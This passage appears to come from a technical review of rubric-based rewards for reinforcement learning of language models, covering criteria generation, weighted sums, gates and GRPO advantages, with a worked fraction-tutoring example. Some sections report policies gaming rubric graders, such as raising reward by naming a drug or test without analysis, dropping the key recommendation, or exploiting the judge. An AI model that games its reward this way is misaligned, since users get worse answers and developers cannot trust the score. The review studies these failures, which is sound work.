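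The researchers also compared the generated criteria with human-written ones. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing on the human list. The paper calls this second figure the "hallucination rate", which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if two annotators didn't think of it. But models also wrote more criteria that were strict but unnecessary (13.7% of the total, against 8.4% for people).

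An unnecessary criterion can reverse the judge's verdict. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected a response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. Another user wanted code to convert every possible SQL query into a different database language. People preferred the response that called this infeasible and offered to handle a subset, but the model-written rubric penalised it for being incomplete.

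These are selected examples, and on average the judges' own criteria still helped, although safety was an exception. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the preferred response in 33.8% of the safety pairs without a rubric, and in 31.3% to 38.8% with criteria from three generation methods. Human-written criteria raised its accuracy to 95%. There are only about 80 safety pairs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The paper attributes the gap to models' failure to propose criteria for when a response should refuse.

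### Criteria from comparing responses

A model writing criteria from a prompt alone has to predict what will separate good responses from bad ones, but it can compare actual responses if it is given some. *OpenRubrics* (2025) gives a model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, has it write criteria based on their differences, and discards rubrics that don't reproduce the original preference.

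*Chasing the Tail* argues that the most useful contrast is between two very good responses. Its theory starts from a policy that trains until it reaches the best balance between raising the measured reward and staying close to the original model. Let $u$ be a response's measured reward and $f^{-1}(u)$ its true quality, both scaled so that the original model's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trained policy's expected true quality is then

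$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The weight $w(u)$ grows quickly with $u$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tenth of responses with the highest measured reward carries 63% of the total weight, and the lower half carries less than 1%. A reward can therefore confuse bad responses with terrible ones at little cost, but if it misjudges the responses near the top, training pushes the policy towards the wrong ones.

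The derivation assumes that the measured reward can reorder the true ranking but never creates ties. Rubrics often create ties, because two responses that meet the same criteria get the same score. The result also depends on $\beta$. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model is strong, the weights are nearly equal, so errors lower in the ranking also matter.

The researchers break ties among the highest-scoring responses by repeatedly revising the rubric. Each time, they score a pool of responses with the current rubric, show the top two to GPT-4.1, and have it add or rewrite criteria to capture what distinguishes them. In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both earned 18 of 20 points. GPT-4.1 then added a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and made other changes to the rubric, after which the responses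 scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics from several versions of this procedure. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B.

| Rubrics | Wins, health | HealthBench score | Wins, finance |
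|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Revised with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins. This was deliberate, to keep disagreement between writer and judge out of the experiment, but it means some of the wins could reflect GPT-4.1's own biases. HealthBench is a better check because its criteria come from physicians, and the gains there are smaller but rank in much the same order.

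The evidence for the proposed mechanism is more mixed. On pairs of strong responses, revising the rubrics with four pairs of great responses raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40.3% to 49.2%, with ties counted as wrong. Adding diversity lowered agreement to 47.9% but produced the better policy, so something besides accuracy on strong responses must also have helped.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, combine several of these methods to build rubrics for about 110,000 questions:

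1. A model writes criteria from the question, a reference response and a set of principles for good rubrics.
2. Several models do this independently, and a further step merges their lists and resolves conflicts.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds harder criteria that capture what makes an answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles an edge case within a certain running time.

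Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from each stage. Its HealthBench score was 60.9 with rubrics that a single model wrote directly, 63.8 with the principles and reference response, 65.0 after merging, and 66.2 with the harder criteria. On a second medical benchmark, the harder criteria helped most, raising the score from 75.6 to 79.5. Adding criteria that penalise errors lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to graders' poor accuracy with negative criteria.

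Harder criteria leave a strong policy something to learn, but they can also require things the user never wanted. Someone who needs a short script to rename ten files doesn't care about its running time. The strict but unnecessary criteria in *RubricBench* are a reason to check new criteria against the prompt as well as good responses.

### Rewriting the question

Some questions are too open for any method to produce a precise rubric. A good answer to "explain machine learning" could cover hundreds of points, so the criteria have to be vague or arbitrary. *QUBRIC* addresses this by changing the question as well as the rubric.

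The procedure first collects answers from four strong models and extracts their key points. A model picks one or two of these points and writes a narrower question, usually a realistic scenario, with those points as the core of the answer. Another model then compares a strong response with one from the policy and writes criteria for what the policy's response lacks. Finally, a filter keeps only the questions and rubrics on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

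The key points prevent rubrics that every response fails. One user had asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". Without key points, the rewriting model turned this into a question about the upper limit in a named 2018 guideline, and the rubric required a figure from that guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, which left GRPO with no training signal. With key points, the question became a case about a powerlifter with a high test result. Ten of the thirteen criteria, including ruling out natural causes, were met by some responses and not others.

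A 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 before this training and 76.5 after it on the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares responses in pairs. Training with rubrics for the original questions lowered the score to 68.6, so a rubric reward can make a model worse, although the same training raised its score on a test of long conversations from 40.2 to 44.5. On ArenaHard, rewording the questions without narrowing them gave 67.1, and scenarios without key points gave 73.6.

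Part of the gain came from steps other than rewriting. The score was 69.7 without the filter, and 71.1 when the model wrote criteria from the strong response alone. With the full method, accuracy on strict formatting instructions fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

Rewriting a question can also remove what made it a useful test. A clearer version of the question about savings would state the interest rate, so the policy would get no practice in noticing that it was missing. A tutor also needs practice with unclear questions, because pupils often can't say exactly what they don't understand.

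## Turning verdicts into partial credit

GRPO needs a single number for each response, so a formula has to combine the verdicts on the individual criteria. The usual formula gives a response points for each criterion it meets. A response that meets only some of them earns partial credit, a reward between the minimum and the maximum.

### The weighted sum

Suppose a rubric has $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the grader's verdict $v_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

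$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A response that meets every criterion gets 1, and one that meets none gets 0. If there is only one criterion and a program checks it, the weight cancels out and the formula gives the verifiable reward used in RLVR.

A judge can give partial credit for a single criterion instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) let the judge award any number of points from 0 up to the criterion's weight, then divide the total by the sum of the weights.

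Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights to make rewards comparable between prompts with different rubrics. The division makes no difference within a GRPO group that shares one rubric, because GRPO measures advantages in standard deviations. It does matter if a developer adds the rubric reward to another reward or mixes rubrics within a group. *MetaRubric* (2026) mixes rubrics by grouping responses to a prompt with responses to an altered version of that prompt, which has its own rubric.

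### A worked example

A pupil is stuck on 3/4 ÷ 1/2 and has written 3/8, the result of multiplying the fractions. The policy generates four replies:

1. "Flip the second fraction and multiply. 3/4 × 2/1 = 6/4, so the answer is 1½."
2. "Dividing by 1/2 means asking how many halves fit into 3/4. Draw a bar and shade three quarters of it. How many half-bars fit into the shaded part?"
3. "You multiplied by 1/2, but you need to divide. Flip the first fraction, then multiply. What do you get?"
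4. "Your 3/8 is the product of the two fractions. Division requires the multiplicative inverse of the divisor."

Reply 3 teaches a false rule, since flipping the first fraction leads to 2/3.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics is correct | 5 | met | met | not met | met |
| The reply withholds the final answer | 4 | not met | met | met | met |
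| The reply addresses the pupil's own mistake | 3 | not met | not met | met | met |
| The reply asks a question the pupil can act on | 2 | not met | met | met | not met |
| The language suits the pupil | 1 | met | met | met | not met |
| Reward | | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Advantage | | −1.63 | +0.82 | 0 | +0.82 |

The weights add up to 15. Reply 2 earns 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 12 points, so its reward is 12/15, or 0.80. The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.16. (This is the population standard deviation. *MetaRubric* uses the sample standard deviation, which would give advantages of −1.41, +0.71, 0 and +0.71.)

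If only a perfect reply earned a reward, all four would get zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. With partial credit, training makes reply 1 less likely and replies 2 and 4 more likely.

But training does nothing to discourage reply 3. It loses 5 points for its false rule and earns the other 10, which puts it exactly at the group's mean. In a weaker group, with reply 2 replaced by another copy of reply 1, the mean would have been 0.57 and reply 3 would have had an advantage of +0.58, so training would have reinforced the false rule. A larger weight for correct mathematics, which someone would have to choose, would make this less likely.

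### Subtracting points for errors

Some rubrics list errors as criteria with negative weights, so that a verdict of "met" costs points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for such rubrics:

$$r=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a response with every merit and no errors gets exactly 1. Including the negative weights would allow rewards above 1. With weights of 5, 4 and −1, for example, the best response would get 9/8. The clip function then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

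A penalty looks harsher than a missed point, but under GRPO it often makes no difference. In the tutoring rubric, suppose "The mathematics contains an error", with a weight of −5, replaces "The mathematics is correct". The rewards become 0.10, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.70, but the advantages are exactly the same as before. In both versions an error puts a reply 5 points behind an otherwise identical reply, and GRPO counts only such differences. (The wording may still affect how accurately a grader answers.)

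The two versions differ once clipping takes effect. A reply with an error and merits worth 5 points then gets 0, the same as a reply with that error and no merits, so training can no longer favour the better reply.

### Sparse and graded rewards

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a response that meets every criterion and 0 to any other, so it is sparse when perfect responses are rare. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, and the policy meets each of them 60% of the time, independently of the others. Only 1.7% of responses will be perfect, and 76% of groups of sixteen will contain no perfect response. The policy learns nothing from those groups because every response in them gets 0. Partial credit would give some responses higher rewards than others in nearly all of them.

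Longer rubrics can also separate responses more finely. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that an all-or-nothing reward has two levels, while the number of possible rewards under a rubric can grow as fast as the number of combinations of verdicts. The five tutoring criteria allow 32 combinations but only 16 different rewards, because some combinations add up to the same total, as they did for replies 2 and 4. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes removing prompts with fewer than four criteria from the training data, because short rubrics tended to separate responses poorly.

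Bhattarai and colleagues also argue that splitting a judgement into criteria reduces noise. If the grader's errors on the criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the error in the reward has variance

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}$$

For the tutoring weights this is 55/225 of $\tau^2$, or about a quarter, which is roughly what averaging four independent judgements would give. But a grader that misunderstands a reply will probably get several criteria wrong at once, and averaging doesn't remove these shared errors.

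Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, used partial credit to train a 14-billion-parameter model on tasks that require many calls to tools such as calendars and databases. The reward for each attempt was the fraction of essential criteria it met, so an attempt that met three of five earned 0.6. The share of test tasks on which the model scored at least 0.75 rose from 7.7% to 17.3%.

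They say that rewarding only complete success would have given no signal on more than 85% of attempts. This overstates the problem, since a failed attempt gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group succeeds. If every attempt had a 15% chance of success, only 7% of groups of sixteen would contain no success at all. The real share is probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on easy tasks. Dumitru and colleagues report no run with an all-or-nothing reward, so their result doesn't show how much partial credit contributed. (Their post also promotes the company's training data.)

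*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares exact-match rewards with partial credit on questions with short reference answers. One version of a 3-billion-parameter model earned a reward only for an exact match, while the other earned partial credit for overlapping words. Their average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same, at 48.0% and 48.2% respectively. Partial credit may help more with long answers, where a perfect response is rarer, but this experiment didn't test that.

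### Results of training with rubrics

In their main experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They compared five rewards:

- the judge's overall score for the response, from 1 to 10
- the judge's overall score after comparing the response with a reference answer
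- a weighted sum over a short list of generic criteria
- a weighted sum over criteria written for the prompt
- an overall score from 1 to 10 by a judge that could see the criteria written for the prompt

The last of these worked best. Compared with the plain overall score, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The gain over scoring against a reference answer was much smaller, and the paper calls it "small but consistent".

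So the experiment supports showing the judge a rubric more strongly than it supports using a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums may be brittle, though they are easier to interpret.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% could come from training on that model's biases. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have correct answers. The advantage also varied with the judge. In further medical training runs with four judges, policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% when the judge saw the rubric, and between 22.0% and 25.4% when it didn't. The gap was 4.7 points with the smallest judge and 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

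*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) offers a cleaner test of grading by separate criteria. The method works as follows:

1. A 72-billion-parameter model writes a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions. It looks at responses of varying quality, lists the ways a response could fail, and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100.
2. The policy writes two responses to each instruction.
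3. The large model scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the program takes the average. If code can check an item, the program averages the code's result with the judge's score.
4. A weighted average combines the item scores, using importance as the weight.
5. The program keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. The policy then trains to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

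The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO learns from pairs of responses, so the weighted score only determines which response in each pair is preferred, and the size of the gap between the two scores isn't used in training.

The researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared it with an overall score that the same large model gave each response, again averaged over 25 samples, and with Skywork, a leading preference reward model.

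| Benchmark | Before training | Overall score | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness. Checklists beat the overall score on all four, even though the same model did the grading for both methods. (Three of the five values behind the 70.3 are identical to those for another method in the paper's table, so one row may contain a copying error.) Skywork did slightly better than checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. The title's claim therefore holds for following instructions, but less clearly for general helpfulness.

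An overall score can miss a large difference in quality between two responses. In one example, the instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish. One response was correct, and the other was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both an overall score of 100, but with the checklist it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

Checklists were weak on safety. On a benchmark that tests whether a reward picks the better of two responses, they were right on 71.4% of the safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. According to the paper, the method isn't meant to replace safety training.

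Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using more rubrics than any of the other GRPO experiments discussed here. A model turned scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy answered each question 32 times without the passage. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was given both the passage and the rubric.

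On questions held back from training, the model earned 26.1% of the available points before training and 71.7% after. A version trained to imitate answers from the same documents earned 41.8%. The same judge scored the training and test answers, so the researchers acknowledge that some of this gain could come from exploiting the judge.

Four outside benchmarks with fixed answers are a better check. Accuracy on the mathematics tests rose from 84.5% to 85.4% for GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% for MATH. It also rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond, where questions have four options, so the model started at about random guessing on both. These figures come from a single training run, and the paper does not compare partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward or an overall score. The results show that training with partial credit can work, but not that partial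 credit caused the improvement.

### When an all-or-nothing reward works better

He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, such as recommending five to eight hikes in order of duration, with headings in a particular format. A grader model, fine-tuned on human verdicts, checked each criterion. One version of Maverick earned 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. Another earned the fraction of criteria met, and a third earned the average of these two rewards.

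| Reward | Single request | Long conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Each score is the percentage of responses that met every criterion. The system prompt column covers standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation.

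The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the fractional reward was 8 points better on long conversations. On single requests, however, the fractional reward left the model 11 points worse than before training. The paper doesn't explain this difference. There is also an error in the third row, where the three scores average 52.8, not the listed 55.7, so we can't tell whether the mixed reward beat the fractional one.

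He and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The first is that the benchmark counts only perfect responses, so the all-or-nothing reward trained the policy on exactly what the test measured. This is plausible, and it limits how far the result applies to tutoring, where a reply with one small flaw can still be useful.

Their second suggestion is that the fractional reward is noisier because the grader makes mistakes on individual criteria. But those mistakes also affect an all-or-nothing reward. If a grader is right 95% of the time on each of eight criteria, a perfect response gets the full all-or-nothing reward only 66% of the time, while one mistake lowers its fractional reward by only an eighth. These mistakes are a bigger problem for the fractional reward when responses are far from perfect, because most mistakes would then leave an all-or-nothing reward at zero.

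The model's starting level probably mattered too. Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the test prompts. If it did similarly well on the training prompts, most groups contained both successes and failures, and the all-or-nothing reward wasn't sparse. A small model learning to tutor would probably meet every criterion far less often, which would make the same reward sparse.

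### When easy criteria crowd out hard ones

If the policy meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, its expected reward under the weighted sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{\sum_j w_j p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Raising $p_j$ by a tenth adds the same credit for every criterion of equal weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contrasts a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to drink enough water. If the two have equal weight, they earn equal credit, but the reminder is far easier to produce.

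The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the weighted sum and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria about whether the response gets the main decision right.

They also tested the reward before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item, such as a test or a drug, without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore get a higher reward by dropping that recommendation and naming a test or a drug.

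To check whether the weighted sum was responsible for the loss, the researchers kept the criteria word for word but put them into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the response met all of its criteria. This recovered about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum caused only part of it.

Once every response in a group meets the easy criteria, the policy can move on to the harder ones only if some of its responses meet them. If none does, training keeps favouring whichever response does best on the remaining minor items.

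*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports some evidence that accounting for difficulty helps. Its reward uses item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing that estimate how hard each question is. The researchers sorted the medical and science criteria into four bands each, by how often the untrained policy met them. Their method beat ordinary GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight bands, including all the harder ones.

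Partial credit can also slow training down when mediocre responses are common, according to Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In a simplified model of training, each response $y$ has a score that determines its probability $\pi(y)$, and this score grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's current expected reward. Suppose a policy gives a perfect response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and a useless one otherwise, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The expected reward is 0.26. The mediocre response's score then grows at a rate of 0.12 and the perfect one's at 0.0074, about sixteen times more slowly. If the mediocre response earned nothing, its score would fall while the perfect one's rose.

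Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay near mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. The proof covers a single prompt and assumes that every possible response contributes to each update. Real training uses samples, and 85% of groups of sixteen responses from this policy would contain no perfect one. Without partial credit, the policy would learn nothing from those groups, which the proof does not account for. In experiments where a program could check the outputs, the researchers found that rewarding partly correct outputs can hurt if the policy starts out noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

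Partial credit can reward the best response in a bad group. If all four replies to the pupil had taught the false rule about flipping the first fraction, the friendliest and clearest reply would have had the highest advantage. With an all-or-nothing reward, the policy would have learned nothing from that group, which would have been better for the pupil. Yu and colleagues limit this problem by setting the reward to zero when a response clearly fails an essential criterion.

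## Weighting the criteria

Most rubrics use weights, so a response can make up for failing one criterion by doing well on others. Yu and colleagues instead set the reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion, however well it does on the rest.

### What a weight means

When rubric scores are added together, the weights determine how much success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. The rubric for the pupil stuck on 3/4 ÷ 1/2 gave 5 points for correct mathematics, 4 for withholding the answer, 3 for addressing the pupil's mistake, 2 for asking a question and 1 for suitable language. All else equal, a reply that gets the mathematics wrong but addresses the mistake and asks a question (3 + 2 = 5) earns as much as a correct reply that does neither, though few teachers would consider the two equally good.

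The total weight of a category also depends on how many criteria it has. Splitting "suitable language" into four criteria worth 1 point each would make language count for as much as withholding the answer. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 rubrics for questions about images, with criteria weighted from 1 to 5. Criteria about visual perception average 3.40 and those about style 2.30, but there are so many more perception criteria that they carry about 17 times as much weight in total.

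Some comparisons come out the same under any positive weights. In the example, reply 2 scores higher than reply 1 because it met every criterion that reply 1 met and two more. Other comparisons depend on the weights. Replies 2 and 4 tied at 12 points because addressing the mistake, which only reply 4 did, had a weight of 3, and the two criteria that only reply 2 met had weights of 2 and 1. Raising the weight for addressing the mistake to 4 would put reply 4 ahead.

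### When adding is justified

Multi-attribute value theory, a branch of decision analysis that studies such trade-offs, gives a condition for using a weighted sum. When two responses get the same verdicts on some criteria, which response is better must depend only on the criteria where they differ. A weighted sum always has this property because the shared verdicts add the same amount to both totals. If people's judgements don't have it, no choice of weights can reproduce them.

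The tutoring rubric does not meet the condition. If two correct replies are identical except that one ends with a question the pupil can act on, the reply with the question is better. But if both replies tell the pupil to flip the first fraction, ending with "What do you get?" makes the pupil practise a false rule, so the reply without the question does less harm. The question would need a positive weight in the first pair and a negative weight in the second.

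*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of dependency between criteria. The first is a prerequisite, as when a response deserves less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. The second is activation, as when a penalty for leaving out a caveat about medical uncertainty should apply mainly when the response gives clinical advice. A weighted sum ignores both, so it can give the wrong reward even if every criterion is judged correctly.

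One criterion's value can depend on another, even when both are worded so that a grader can decide each in isolation, as Gunjal and colleagues require. For example, a grader can decide whether a reply asks a question without checking its mathematics, but the question is only worth asking if the mathematics is right.

### Gates

A gate is a criterion whose failure sets or caps the reward whatever the other verdicts are. If criterion 1 is a gate that sets the reward to zero, the formula becomes

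$$r = v_1\cdot\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

When correct mathematics is the gate, the four tutoring replies score 0.40, 0.80, 0 and 0.80, and their advantages are −0.30, +0.90, −1.51 and +0.90. Training now discourages reply 3, which taught the false rule but scored exactly the mean under the weighted sum.

A gate against one fault can also weaken the training signal against another. Reply 1, which gave away the answer, had an advantage of −1.63 under the weighted sum but only −0.30 with the gate, because the zero for reply 3 lowers the mean and widens the spread.

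A very large weight can partly replace a gate. If correct mathematics were worth 11 points, more than the other four criteria together, every correct reply would score higher than every incorrect one. But if every reply in a group taught the false rule, training would still reinforce the best of them, which a gate would prevent.

The drawback of a gate is that one wrong verdict can decide the whole reward. If the grader wrongly fails the mathematics in reply 2, the reply's reward falls from 0.80 to 0 with the gate, and from 0.80 to 0.47 without it. The advantages differ less because GRPO rescales them. Reply 2's advantage falls from +0.90 to −0.90 with the gate, and from +0.82 to −0.73 without it. If the grader instead overlooks the false rule in reply 3, that reply's reward rises from 0 to full marks. The risk grows with each added gate. With four gates and a grader who is right 95% of the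 time on each, a perfect response loses its whole reward about 19% of the time.

Gates also make rewards sparse again. If the policy gets the mathematics right in 5% of its replies, 44% of groups of sixteen will contain no correct reply, and the policy will learn nothing from those groups.

Lv and colleagues tested a form of gating in which failing a prerequisite cancels only the credit for the criteria that depend on it. It did worse than a plain weighted sum on all three benchmarks for both models they trained, averaging 64.0 against 66.4 for one model and 64.1 against 66.6 for the other. This is a reason to use few gates, though a single, well-chosen gate on a criterion that graders judge accurately could still help.

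### Stated weight and actual influence

A criterion's stated weight can differ greatly from its influence on training. Let $v_{ij}$ be the verdict on criterion $j$ for response $i$, let $p_j$ be the share of the group that meets the criterion, and let $W$ be the sum of the weights. The reward of response $i$ is $\frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j v_{ij}$, and the group's mean reward is $\frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j p_j$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the advantage:

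$$A_i=\frac{1}{W\sigma}\sum_j w_j\,(v_{ij}-p_j)$$

*CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training agents, derives the same formula with a small constant added to $\sigma$. If every response meets criterion $j$, then $v_{ij}$ and $p_j$ are both 1, and if no response meets it, both are 0. The criterion's term is zero in either case. The criterion doesn't change $\sigma$ either, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change their spread, so it has no effect whatever its weight.

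When the responses differ on a criterion, the typical size of its term is proportional to $w_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, where $w_j$ is the criterion's weight and $p_j$ is the fraction of responses that meet it. For a given weight, this expression is largest when half of the responses meet the criterion. It is therefore larger for a criterion with weight 3 that half of the responses meet (1.5) than for one with weight 5 that 15 of 16 meet (1.21).

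A criterion often gets the same verdict on every response to a prompt, so it gives no signal for training. Tyagi and colleagues sampled groups of responses to 1,300 prompts, using two models that had not yet had any rubric training. In each group, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every response, and 20% to 33% by none. Roughly half of the criteria with the highest weights gave no signal, and a criterion's weight was almost unrelated to how much its verdicts varied. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports higher figures, with 52% to 81% of criteria unanimous depending on the dataset and model.

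Little is lost when every response meets a criterion, since the policy has nothing to learn from it at that point. A criterion that no response meets is a bigger problem, because the policy still has to learn it, and raising its weight won't help until at least one response succeeds.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Tyagi and colleagues argue that a weight has two jobs, to state how much a criterion matters and to direct training, and that one fixed number can't do both. Their method, POW3R, keeps the stated weights but multiplies each by a factor that changes as the policy learns:

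1. It sorts the criteria into categories, such as truthfulness and style, and gives each category an equal share of the reward.
2. After each pass through the training prompts, it calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on each criterion.
3. It divides this by the weighted average for the category. The new factor is halfway between the result and 1, within limits of 0.67 and 1.5.
4. It moves the old factor a fifth of the way towards the new one.

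With $K$ categories and a factor $\alpha_j$ for each criterion, the reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{j\in k} w_j\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j\in k} w_j\alpha_j}$$

The researchers compared POW3R with three other rewards, including one with equal categories but no changing factors. Each score is an average over three training runs. The image scores are the percentage of rubric points earned, and the health scores come from a hard subset of HealthBench.

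| Policy and test | Before training | All-or-nothing | Weighted sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 42.8 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, health | 28.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, health | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
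| Gemma 3 4B, health | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R had the best score in every row, but roughly half of its lead over the weighted sum came from the equal categories. The all-or-nothing reward barely changed any model's score. Before training, these models completely succeeded on only 2% to 18% of prompts, whereas the model that did well with such a reward in He and colleagues' experiment started at about half.

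The image test scored policies by the original weighted sum. Policies trained on other weights scored higher than a policy trained on the original weights, which supports the argument that evaluating a policy and training it are different jobs.

The paper's explanation of why POW3R works is less convincing. The paper says that the weighted sum puts 45% to 51% of the weight on criteria that can't teach the policy anything, and that POW3R widens the spread of rewards by 25% to 37%. But in a plain weighted sum, a criterion with the same verdict for every response adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean reward. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any widening of the spread. POW3R can only help by changing the balance between criteria on which responses differ, which includes breaking ties and restoring the influence of a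 category in which most criteria have the same verdict for every response.

The claim that POW3R learns 2.5 to 4 times faster also warrants caution. One model trained with POW3R reached a score of 46 by the first checkpoint, after 83 updates, while the version with equal categories took 332. The stated batch settings allow at most 32 prompts per update, so 83 updates would cover at most about a third of the 8,000 training prompts. POW3R's factors all start at 1 and change only after a full pass through the prompts, so the two versions should still have had identical rewards. The early lead must come from something the paper doesn't describe or from ordinary variation between runs.

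Other papers use simpler rules. As a comparison method, *RuACT* (2026) multiplies each criterion's weight by $1+2p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the share of responses in the current group that meet criterion $j$. The factor is 1 when all or none of the responses meet the criterion, and 1.5 when half do. *CompoWorld* makes the weight proportional to a constant plus $1-p_j$, so criteria that most responses fail count for more.

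Another remedy is to standardise the parts of a reward separately before adding them, as methods such as GDPO and PAPO do. Tyagi and colleagues cite GDPO for the finding that standardising only the total can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Applied to single criteria, the advantage becomes proportional to

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{v_{ij}-p_j}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

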